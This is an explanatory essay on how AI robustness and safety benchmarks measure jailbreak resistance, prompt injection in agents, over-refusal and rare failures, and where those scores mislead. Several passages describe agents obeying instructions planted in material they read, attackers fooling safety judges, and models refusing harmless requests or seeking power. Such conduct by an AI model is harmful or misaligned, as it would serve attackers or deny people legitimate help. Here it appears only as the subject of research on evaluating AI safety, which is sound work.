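J is 1 if the judge rules that the model complied with the request and 0 if not. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, so a compliance rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points. The version of HarmBench used in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) has 410, which reduces the margin to about five points.

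An attack success rate resembles one minus robust accuracy and depends just as much on how good the attack is. Averaging it over attack methods understates what an attacker can achieve, as it did in the 2017 competition. If each of five methods gets answers to a different 10% of the requests, their average success rate is 10%, but someone who tries all five gets answers to half the requests. All requests also count equally, so an answer to a request for an insulting joke raises the rate as much as usable instructions for a weapon.

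The judge adds a source of error that image benchmarks don't have, since an image classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't. Suppose the judge flags 5% of harmless replies by mistake and misses 10% of harmful ones. If a model complies with 1% of requests, the measured rate is 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 5%, or about 5.9%. If it complies with 2%, the measured rate is only 6.7%, even though the true rate has doubled. Judge errors therefore distort the measured rate most when the model is nearly safe, which is when a tester most needs to know whether any failures remain.

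A judge's errors are unlikely to cancel out. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of automated safety tests on small language models, found that ambiguous verdicts on HarmBench and similar suites were systematically related to prompt difficulty and model capability. A judge can therefore be less reliable for some models than for others.

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. JailbreakBench therefore includes 100 harmless requests on matching topics to test whether a defence also makes the model refuse ordinary users.

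### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that research on attacks has become less rigorous since it moved from image classifiers to language models. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had earlier broken many defences for image classifiers. The four authors point out that even the "toy" problem of small pixel changes is still largely unsolved after a decade, and they think the new problems are harder in three ways.

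Attacks on language models and agents are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers. Image attacks have a pixel budget because the right answer depends on the picture, and replacing a cat with a dog would simply change the right answer. A chatbot should never give certain answers, whatever the input, so there is no natural limit on what an attacker may type. "Harmful" also has no formal definition. For example, if a user pastes in harmful text and has the model repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user has learned nothing new.

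Robustness problems are harder to solve for language models than for image classifiers. With images, an attack program can follow the gradient to find worse cases than people do. Text is made of separate units that can't be changed by a small amount, and nobody has a formula for harmfulness that a program could maximise, so people still find the strongest attacks on language models. A developer therefore can't treat the result of an automatic search as a good estimate of the worst case, and people designing defences have no clear mathematical property to aim for.

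Evaluation is harder too, partly because the judges are unreliable. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. Attackers can also make judges misclassify replies. If a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful replies as the judge. People make mistakes too, since a non-expert can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two groups that test a model of the same name a month apart may have tested different systems.

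Rando and colleagues check six research areas against seven such difficulties. They find six of the difficulties in jailbreak research and six in research on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending email. The success of a prompt injection is often easier to measure than that of a jailbreak, because a tester can check whether the agent sent the email, but realistic test environments are expensive to build.

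The paper also sets out four opposing views:

- The problems look harder because researchers have stopped working on a toy version and started on the real one. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for something like this in 2018.
- Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image errors, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. The paper answers that the same knowledge can take many forms, including a series of harmless-looking pieces, so it is hard to define or check "never".
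- Several layers of safeguards might make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but object that complicated and secret systems prevent outsiders from testing them rigorously.
- Newer models are already harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but write that worst-case security has "barely improved", since most models still produce harmful replies under attack.

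The last disagreement matters most for scoring. The paper supports its answer with case studies and argument, not with a measured trend. Its standard is also very strict. If a model fails whenever any successful attack input exists, then every current model fails, just as every image classifier has a full worst-case error of 100%. A model that takes a skilled attacker a month to break then scores no better than one that takes a minute. Measuring the time or money needed for a successful attack would capture that difference, but the result would depend on the attacker. A single success may also be enough to cause harm when the information is dangerous, which is why Rando and colleagues worry more about rare failures as models become more capable.

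For scientific work, they recommend narrow, formal problems like the pixel budget. Gilmer and colleagues took nearly the opposite view when they complained that the budget described no real attacker. Both views can be right, because Gilmer and colleagues were asking what would make systems safer, while the recommendation is about what researchers can measure.

### Scores that rise with general capability

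A model may also get a better safety score simply because it is a better model. Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. To find out which benchmarks allow it, they compared safety scores with general capability across 26 chat models:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put each benchmark on the same scale.
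2. They combined the 12 scores into one weighted sum, choosing the weights so that the sum captured as much as possible of the variation between models. This is the first principal component, and it accounted for 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by this capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe by that measure. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 40% as low. They also tested image classifiers, with ordinary ImageNet accuracy as the capability measure.

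| Robustness test | Inputs | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Sentences that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5 |
| AdvGLUE | Altered versions of standard language questions | 65.5 |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same, with stronger alterations | 45.8 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | HarmBench requests | −28.4 to −42.8 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9 |
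| Pixel attack on ImageNet | Changes of up to 8/255 | −41.8 |

ImageNet-A ranks classifiers almost exactly as ordinary accuracy does. The unaltered questions behind AdvGLUE already had a 61.7% correlation with capability, so altering them did little to make the test measure something else. Jailbreak resistance did not improve with capability, but most of the negative correlations are weak evidence that more capable models are worse. With 26 models, a correlation of −31% is compatible with anything from roughly −60% to +10%.

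Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed tests are more prone to safetywashing than attacks that adapt. This fits the image results, but the jailbreak prompts were also fixed, since they were designed on other models and then reused. The difference may also arise because a model scores well on a jailbreak test by withholding an answer, but on ANLI and ImageNet-A by finding the right one.

About half of the safety benchmarks examined in *Safetywashing* were highly correlated with capability. Image corruption benchmarks had a similar problem, since most of the improvement in mCE between AlexNet and ResNet-50 came from better general accuracy. Dan Hendrycks, who helped create ImageNet-C, is also an author of *Safetywashing*. The paper criticizes later corruption research for moving away from metrics that controlled for capability, such as relative mCE. It concludes that asking people to use a benchmark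 properly doesn't work, and that designers should build the control into the main score.

### How stable are these correlations?

If better models make fewer dangerous mistakes, their users are safer, even when the correlation is high. The argument is about where safety researchers should spend their time. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) advises them to work on problems that larger models won't solve anyway.

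Under that post, a commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations describe the history of AI more than the benchmarks. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers may also have given them more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability itself had no effect. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with special safety training. One of the authors, adamk, agreed that the correlations depend on the models and do not show causation, but defended them as a practical starting point.

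Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation doesn't measure how much a score rises. If every model scores between 70.0 and 70.5 in exact order of capability, the correlation is 100%, but no company could advertise the difference as a breakthrough. The author agreed that the paper could have explained this better.

Later results support the first objection. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied R-Judge, in which a model reads records of agents' actions and decides whether each is safe. One of its measures is specificity, the share of safe records that the model labels safe. Specificity correlated at 0.85 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, among the first nine models, but at 0.16 among 20 models.

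The choice of metric mattered as much as the choice of models. R-Judge's official score is F1 for unsafe records, the measure that Koh and colleagues used for each species in iWildCam. This score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU on the same 20 models, so whether R-Judge looks like a capability test can depend on how one turns the same verdicts into a score.

F1 has another defect here. Of R-Judge's 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that calls every record unsafe finds all of them, and 52.7% of its warnings are right, so its F1 is

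2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best specificity, at 0.97, but its score of 0.702 was barely above that of the program that reads nothing.

### One number for an agent's safety

Wang and colleagues asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could rely on one safety score. They ran R-Judge alongside two tests in which the model itself acts. InjecAgent measures how often an agent resists planted instructions. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful multi-step tasks and measures how much of each it completes. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

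| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm and nearly the least safe on InjecAgent. AgentHarm's score doesn't separate an agent that refuses a harmful task from one that attempts it and fails, so some of a small model's apparent safety may be incompetence. InjecAgent's score excludes replies that the scoring program can't parse, which left only 38.7% of one model's replies to be scored.

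Model rankings on R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm seemed to run in opposite directions across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many claims about how safety scores relate to one another are based on groups not much larger than seven.

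The one strong relationship was that models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist a separate set of jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so one would hope that they agree. The estimate comes from only 19 models, and its uncertainty range is 0.17 to 0.97.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks with the same subject. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests, yet companies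 often report it as the only bias result for a new model.

Desai and colleagues note that two tests of "refusal" may disagree because one of them is bad or because they define refusal differently. Either way, a model's rank on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on another with the same label.

### Success every time

Language models differ from most image classifiers in another way. Their replies usually contain a random element, so the same model can succeed at a task on Monday and fail on Tuesday. An average success rate hides how often this happens. Let p be the chance of success on one try, and suppose the tries are independent. Then:

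Chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Chance of k successes in k tries = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds on all k. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent try, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and its pass@8 is 99.999999%. A mathematician who can check every proof may care only about pass@k, while a shop that lets an agent handle refunds cares about pass^k.

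Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer service. The best agents at the time completed fewer than half of the tasks in a single try, and fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks in all eight tries.

The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally hard. If a second agent always succeeds at 90% of the tasks and always fails at the other 10%, its average and its pass^8 are both 90%, because repeating a task never changes the result. This agent is easier to work with, since its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. A tester has to repeat the same tasks to tell the two agents apart.

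*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repetition with small changes to the question. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related versions. The tasks are easy for people, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A model gets credit for a family only if it consistently gives correct answers across repeated runs and across the versions.

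The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When the score required consistency, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Part of the drop is expected, because four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only 89% of the time. But the stricter score could also distinguish models whose single-try scores were within two points of one another, since their consistency scores differed by up to 12 points.

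For all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues also compared the consistency score with a lenient one that required only some success in each family. The gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. The models with the largest gaps could evidently do the tasks, but not reliably. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

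A seed question entered the benchmark only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers found a failure on it surprising, so these figures don't measure how often leading models fail at easy tasks in general. The datasets in WILDS have the same limitation. The consistency score is still an average over families, so a model can fail one kind of question every time and lose little of its score.

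### Failures too rare for the test

By the rule of three, even 4,000 independent tries without a failure show only that the failure rate is likely below about one in 1,300. A company whose model answers hundreds of millions of requests will see failures much rarer than that.

Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed a way to predict such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimate the probability that each request will cause a bad reply, rather than recording only whether it did. This probability is tiny for most requests but much larger for a few, so the largest probability in a sample tends to rise as more requests are sampled. They found that, after rescaling, the extreme end of the distribution lies close to a straight line, which they extend to predict the largest probability among more requests than anyone has tested.

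Under this rule, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the largest probability by the same factor, bringing it closer to zero. In an invented example, the most dangerous of 1,000 requests produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, and the most dangerous of 10,000 requests does so once in 1,000. The base-10 logarithm goes from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75.

| Requests | Logarithm of the largest probability | Largest probability |
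|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | −2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.69 | 1 in 49 |

A tester who saw only the first two rows could therefore predict that a million requests would include one that fails about 2% of the time. Jones and colleagues reported useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, for behaviours including helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power.

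This method estimates the extreme rather than the mean, so it is much closer to the original worry about rare failures than an attack success rate is. It also uses information that a pass-or-fail score discards. But the forecast assumes that future requests resemble the test requests. An attacker who invents a new kind of request violates that assumption, so the method is better suited to accidents at large scale than to deliberate attacks.

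### Stress tests averaged into a score

Medical AI offers a case in which researchers who distrusted benchmark scores built another average. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested models on multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with a medical image. Leading models did well on the standard questions, so the researchers changed the questions in five ways:

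1. They removed the images from two whole benchmarks.
2. They removed the images from 175 questions that doctors had judged impossible to answer without them.
3. They reordered the answer options.
4. They replaced wrong options with irrelevant ones, or one of them with "Unknown".
5. They swapped the image for one that made a different option correct.

Each result was informative on its own. Without the images, GPT-5 answered 37.7% of the 175 questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. It had probably picked up patterns in the wording or memorised some public questions. When the researchers swapped the images on 40 questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. GPT-4o usually refused to answer when the image was missing, which was sensible but reduced its accuracy on the 175 questions to 3.4%.

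Gu and colleagues then turned each test into a fragility f between 0 and 1, mostly by measuring changes in accuracy, and averaged the results:

Robustness = (1/5) Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ)

The last column of this table comes from applying their formula to their published results. The middle columns are for the fifth test.

| Model | Standard accuracy, NEJM questions (%) | Original image (%) | Swapped image (%) | Robustness score |
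|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 83.3 | 51.7 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 80.8 | 47.5 | 0.82 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 76.7 | 52.5 | 0.85 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 71.7 | 37.5 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 36.7 | 41.7 | 0.95 |

GPT-4o is rated by far the most robust, partly because it declined to guess. But it also got full marks on the fifth test because its accuracy didn't fall, even though GPT-5 answered more of the altered questions correctly. A model that starts with low accuracy has less accuracy to lose, as was the case for AlexNet on ImageNet-C.

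The five tests also conflict with each other. The first lowers a model's score if its accuracy drops when the images are removed, and the second lowers it if the model can still answer without them. A model that relies on the images as a doctor would hope does well on the second test but loses points on the first. The fourth test treats a model that can see the image as fragile if it does better when the wrong options are irrelevant, although irrelevant options make the question easier for anyone. GPT-5's rise from 66.3% to 90.9% on this test lowered its score.

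None of this undermines the individual findings, and a hospital could learn a lot from the results on the swapped images alone. In the same paper, Gu and colleagues recommend reporting medical benchmark results along separate dimensions, "not averaged across heterogeneous tasks".

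## Why did researchers turn robustness into scores, and what did it change?

Gu and colleagues reduce their findings to one number, as other researchers often do. Some researchers who worry about rare failures have defended this practice, arguing that few people would study a safety problem that had no score.

### The case for a single number

Dan Hendrycks, who helped create ImageNet-C, directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. Its guide *Devising ML Metrics*, which he wrote with help from Thomas Woodside, starts from the claim that metrics drive machine learning, so anyone who wants to influence the field must define a metric that rises as the problem gets closer to a solution. Some researchers dislike averaging the results of different subtests, and the guide calls this reluctance "a very bad idea". Nobody can keep a dozen slightly different numbers in mind,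 and many researchers would rather report one number than eight, so they are much more likely to adopt a test with a single score.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) considered robustness to rare events with large consequences. One example was the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and set off a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. They argued that companies have reasons to make systems fairly robust but few reasons to prepare for events outside their experience. They therefore asked researchers to build benchmarks with extreme and unusual conditions, including some that people find difficult. Even a stop sign can be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED screen, and a driver should ignore one printed on a shirt.

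In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) extended the argument to risks that could permanently damage humanity's prospects. They wrote that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and tractable and "spur large community research efforts".

The argument combines four claims:

1. Machine learning researchers mostly work on problems that have a metric.
2. A good benchmark can therefore draw them to a safety problem that they would otherwise neglect.
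3. A better score on the benchmark means less danger.
4. The improvement goes beyond what general progress in AI would have brought anyway.

### Do researchers follow metrics?

Language technology researchers worked without shared metrics for a long time. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior researchers remembered a small community, centred on a few American institutions, in which everybody knew each other. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded them without asking for deliverables. They showed one another small demonstrations and were impressed if no machine had done such a thing before. Benchmarks spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as the field grew rapidly and turned to statistical methods. Some of the researchers attributed the change to the field's growth, because people could no longer follow progress through people they knew.

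Popular benchmarks now attract a great deal of research. Moritz Hardt reports in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that one website listed more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10. Safety benchmarks have multiplied too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which about 46% of the relevant AI safety benchmarks dated from 2023 and another 15 datasets appeared in the first two months of 2024.

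These counts show that researchers build and use benchmarks, but not that benchmarks brought them to the subject. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would have increased interest in AI safety anyway.

The history of adversarial examples is evidence against the strong claim that researchers needed a lasting leaderboard to take up a problem. RobustBench opened in 2020, but Gilmer and colleagues had already reviewed more than fifty papers on defences in 2018. Those papers did share a simple problem and familiar datasets, so researchers may still have needed a test that was easy to repeat.

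Hendrycks and Mazeika rated twelve research problems from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability. These are four of them:

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection (noticing unusual inputs or behaviour) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Power aversion (keeping AI from seeking power) | 3 | 3 | 2 |

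The ratings fit the idea that measurable problems draw more work, since adversarial robustness had well-known tests and was among the least neglected problems. But the ratings are rough personal estimates, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count having a benchmark as a reason to call a problem tractable. Robustness to rare natural events, which had its own section in the 2021 paper, has no row in the table.

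There is even less evidence about reviewers. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) cites Hardt's view that competition on fixed test sets became the "iron rule" of machine learning research. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) criticises the field for judging work by benchmark numbers or by mathematical guarantees in idealised settings. Many researchers would recognise this norm, but neither paper measures how often reviewers reject robustness papers for low scores, which could be estimated from a sample of conference reviews. To test whether ImageNet-C itself led more researchers to study corruptions, someone would have to compare the change in the number of papers on corruptions after 2019 with the change for a similar problem that had no benchmark.

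### Which concerns make popular benchmarks?

*Devising ML Metrics* gives detailed advice on getting researchers to adopt a benchmark. The benchmark should have at least a few thousand examples, so that researchers can detect a 1% improvement. Models should score low at first, because a score of 90% suggests that little is left to do, and the designers should remove the parts that models have already solved. They should also show that some new method beats a simple baseline. After that, they should leave the benchmark unchanged so that results stay comparable over time, and it should need no further human judgement. One serious shortcoming may keep researchers away, and a popular benchmark becomes more popular because others already use it.

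ImageNet-C and RobustBench follow this advice fairly closely. The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest, which went no further than its warm-up, did not.

| | ImageNet-C | RobustBench | Unrestricted contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | mCE | Robust accuracy | Survival for 90 days |
| Who decides it | A program | A program, plus any stronger attack from outsiders | A panel of human judges |
| Does the test stay the same? | Yes | Mostly | No, attackers keep inventing new pictures |
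| Does a 1% improvement count? | Yes | Yes | No, one confident mistake loses |

The guide says that relying on human judges suggests a benchmark's designers have no well-formed idea of good performance. That seems wrong for the contest, which had an unusually clear standard of success. The organisers needed people because no program could reliably tell whether a strange picture still clearly showed a bird. The guide's practical objection is stronger, since human judgement is expensive and academics need ethics approval to collect it.

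Three benchmarks are too few to establish why some succeed. But if the advice is right, researchers will favour failures that are common, that a program can check and that methods can reduce gradually. Rare failures fit all three criteria poorly. A benchmark with a few thousand examples may be large enough to detect a 1% improvement, but it is too small to distinguish a model that fails once in ten thousand tries from one that fails once in a million.

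### Does a better score mean less danger?

To describe reliability, Hendrycks and Mazeika use "nines". If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, and one that succeeds 99.99% of the time has four. Each extra nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth. If failures occur at random at a steady rate, each extra nine also makes the average wait for a failure ten times as long.

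The formula puts leaderboard progress and the original worry on the same scale:

| Case | Failure rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet on ImageNet-C | 79% | 0.1 |
| DINOv3 on ImageNet-C | about 15% | 0.8 |
| Leader on CIFAR-10 under attack, 2021 | 33% | 0.5 |
| Best CIFAR-10 model under attack, 2024 | about 26% | 0.6 |
| Carlini and colleagues' example of a rare failure | one in a billion | 9 |

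Between AlexNet in 2012 and DINOv3 in 2025, classifiers gained about 0.7 nines of reliability on ImageNet-C. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the benchmark's images are much worse than most photographs and the same models would have more nines in ordinary use. Still, it shows how far the measured progress is from addressing the failures that Carlini and colleagues described.

A leaderboard in percentage points also makes later progress look small. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine points, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9, although each step removes nine tenths of the remaining failures. Researchers who want a visible improvement therefore have good reason to move to a test on which models still do badly.

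Hendrycks and Mazeika offer another justification for gradual progress. They argue that perfect security is unrealistic, so defenders should make attacks require more resources, which discourages some attackers and weakens others. This is reasonable, but robust accuracy doesn't measure the resources an attack requires. A defence that raises robust accuracy from 66% to 74% may add a month to the attacker's work or only a few seconds.

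The researchers who wanted safety benchmarks also knew that targets distort behaviour. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They mention students who take easy courses to protect their grades and academics who chase citations at the expense of useful research. Their main concern was AI systems that exploit flaws in their goals, but the law applies equally to researchers who compete on a safety score.

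Variety was their main protection against this. The 2021 paper warned against concentrating on one simplified version of adversarial robustness, and suggested visible changes, attacks the defender hasn't seen, and attackers who can't see inside the model. *Devising ML Metrics* recommends several kinds of attack, several environments and several writers. It adds that a random number generator contributes very little variety, even if it produces endless examples. ImageNet-C has 3.75 million pictures, but 15 programs made all of them, so by this standard it is much less varied than its size suggests.

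The last of the four claims is that a safety score rises by more than general progress would explain. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to test this by measuring how each new method affects general capability as well as safety. Two years later, *Safetywashing* found that scores on many safety benchmarks still correlated closely with general capability.

### How a reused test can keep working

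Some people also defend benchmarks for reasons that have little to do with safety. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho attributes machine learning's recent rapid progress to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and holding challenges with a fixed metric and a public leaderboard. Where all three are easy, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it and then try a variation. Donoho thinks these practices matter more than deep learning itself. He suggests that if a different method had won the ImageNet competition in 2012, the same investment might have produced similar progress with that method, though this can't be tested.

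If Donoho is right, robustness should improve quickly wherever the three practices are in place. ImageNet-C fits this well, since the best ResNet-50 score improved by 23 points in 15 months. The CIFAR-10 attack leaderboard fits it poorly, since robust accuracy rose by only about seven points in three years even though the data, code and ranking were open. So easy sharing doesn't always bring fast progress, but it does make claims easier to check, and outsiders who retested published defences and training methods found many of them overrated.

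Hardt accepts many of the criticisms of benchmarks, including that they invite gaming, reinforce social biases and depend on poorly paid labelling work. He finds it harder to explain why they have worked at all, since textbook statistical practice is to keep the test set locked away, and machine learning researchers put theirs online. Yet when researchers trained the best-known ImageNet-era networks from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures, the networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The researchers had made ImageNot as unlike ImageNet as they could while keeping it the same size.

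Hardt and Avrim Blum had earlier proposed an explanation based on a rule called the Ladder. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes and tests this rule, under which a leaderboard updates its best score only when a new model beats the old one by a clear margin. Most submissions don't change the best score, so their developers learn very little about the particular test examples. Researchers who respond only to convincing improvements in effect follow the same rule. The number of test examples needed for reliable results then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

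Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can weaken when a benchmark has several criteria. The table uses figures from one of their examples, with noise and fog standing for the two criteria. Lower figures are better.

| Model, in order of submission | Noise | Fog | Equal weights | Fog only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

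On a leaderboard with equal weights, only B sets a new record. If users can choose the weights, C also sets a record when only fog counts. More records mean more feedback, and each piece of feedback reveals something about the test set.

With a fixed number of criteria, the required number of test examples still grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions. But in the worst case it grows exponentially with the number of criteria, and once there are about log k criteria, it grows with √k. A hundredfold increase in submissions then requires ten times as many test examples, whereas logarithmic growth would add only a fixed number.

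Allouah and Duchi then attacked four collections of language-model tests with five to ten criteria each. Their program submitted thousands of random "routers", which send each question to one of two language models. It used the leaderboard's feedback to select useful routers and combined them by majority vote. In one version, the leaderboard revealed only new records for the overall score. In the other, it revealed a router's result on each task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten that router on every task.

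Allouah and Duchi counted how often the final router ranked first on the reused test data but not on fresh data. On average, this happened in 95% of trials with separate task results and 49% with overall records alone. The difference was greatest on the HELM Lite collection, at 99% versus 1%. These trials were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

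Their result gives designers a reason to publish a single number, apart from its being easier to remember. If designers publish a separate result for each corruption, a car maker can learn more about how a model handles fog, but developers also learn more about the test set. This matters most for benchmarks with hidden test data. ImageNet-C's images are public, so developers could always see every error their models made.

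Rankings are also less stable for language models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* notes that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and models trained on the web rarely share the same data. Hardt adds that entering a few weak models in a benchmark that combines many tasks can change the order of the leading ones.

### What the critics would expect

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticizes researchers for treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of general progress. If this applies to robustness, we would expect researchers to describe a gain on one benchmark as a gain in robustness generally. Some did. For example, *The Many Faces of Robustness* treated mixed results as strong support for synthetic benchmarks. But the ImageNet-C and RobustBench papers stated the limits of their scores,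 and often described what those scores measured more carefully than some of the people who used them.

Will Orr and Edward Kang (2024) compare benchmarking to a sport, which would lead us to expect rules of fair play and a great deal of effort over small differences in rank. ImageNet-C's leaderboard admitted only ResNet-50 networks trained on the standard data, much as boxing has weight classes. This made the comparison between networks fairer, but engineers could not learn from it whether a larger network would be safer. Small differences in rank also meant little, since the baselines alone differed by four points of mCE.

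The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024) describe benchmarking as an "epistemic monoculture". According to *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, they argue that it favours certain tasks and pushes other goals aside. If so, robustness researchers should have converged on a few problems and methods. Research on adversarial examples fits this prediction, since its attack rules are nearly uniform and adversarial training dominates its leaderboard, RobustBench. But researchers had converged on small pixel changes before RobustBench existed, so the leaderboard didn't lead them to that narrow problem, though it may have kept them on it.

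Two other sociologists, Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, studied commensuration, the conversion of different qualities into amounts on a common scale. Commensuration makes unlike things easy to compare, and one would expect people to stop discussing the differences it leaves out. The mCE fits this expectation best, since researchers competed on the total for years without settling how much each corruption should count. WILDS is a partial exception because its designers chose a scoring rule to suit each use.

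*Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* recommends judging papers mainly by their ideas and designing experiments to test each one. Several of the most informative results on robustness came from experiments like these, including Mintun and colleagues' study of how closely training edits resemble corruptions and a study that retrained CLIP without drawings. Both studies also used benchmarks to measure their results, so testing ideas and benchmarking can work together.

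### From leaderboards to law

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some of those used in medicine and hiring, to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under its second paragraph, the European Commission must encourage benchmarks and other ways of measuring these levels. The article names no test and sets no minimum score, so the technical standards written under the Act will have to define "appropriate".

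Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the Commission's research centre but write in a personal capacity, expect benchmarks to play a significant part in meeting Article 15. Other parts of the Act provide for the development of benchmarks in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under supervision, and involve an advisory board and a panel of scientists in the work.

Researchers need a leaderboard only to rank models, and Hardt's evidence suggests that rankings carry over to new data better than absolute scores do. Regulators who set a legal minimum have to rely on the absolute scores. A classifier that scored 80% on the original ImageNet test set might score only 67% on the one that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, so it would pass or fail a legal minimum of 75% depending on which set the regulator used.

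*Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, asks how to choose metrics so that good laboratory results justify confidence in a system's behaviour in use. It points out that policymakers and engineers often have to make decisions before any real-world test is possible. In the one direct comparison of corruptions described earlier, performance on real blur improved about a third as much as performance on synthetic blur. A regulator who expected the full synthetic gain in real use would be overconfident.

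Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the objection that safety research could create a false sense of security and lead companies to release models sooner. They considered this a danger for the future, because many companies in 2022 had no credible safety effort. An official pass mark could make the danger more pressing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that developing and using benchmarks has become the most common response to AI risks, but measuring a risk doesn't reduce it unless somebody acts on the result.

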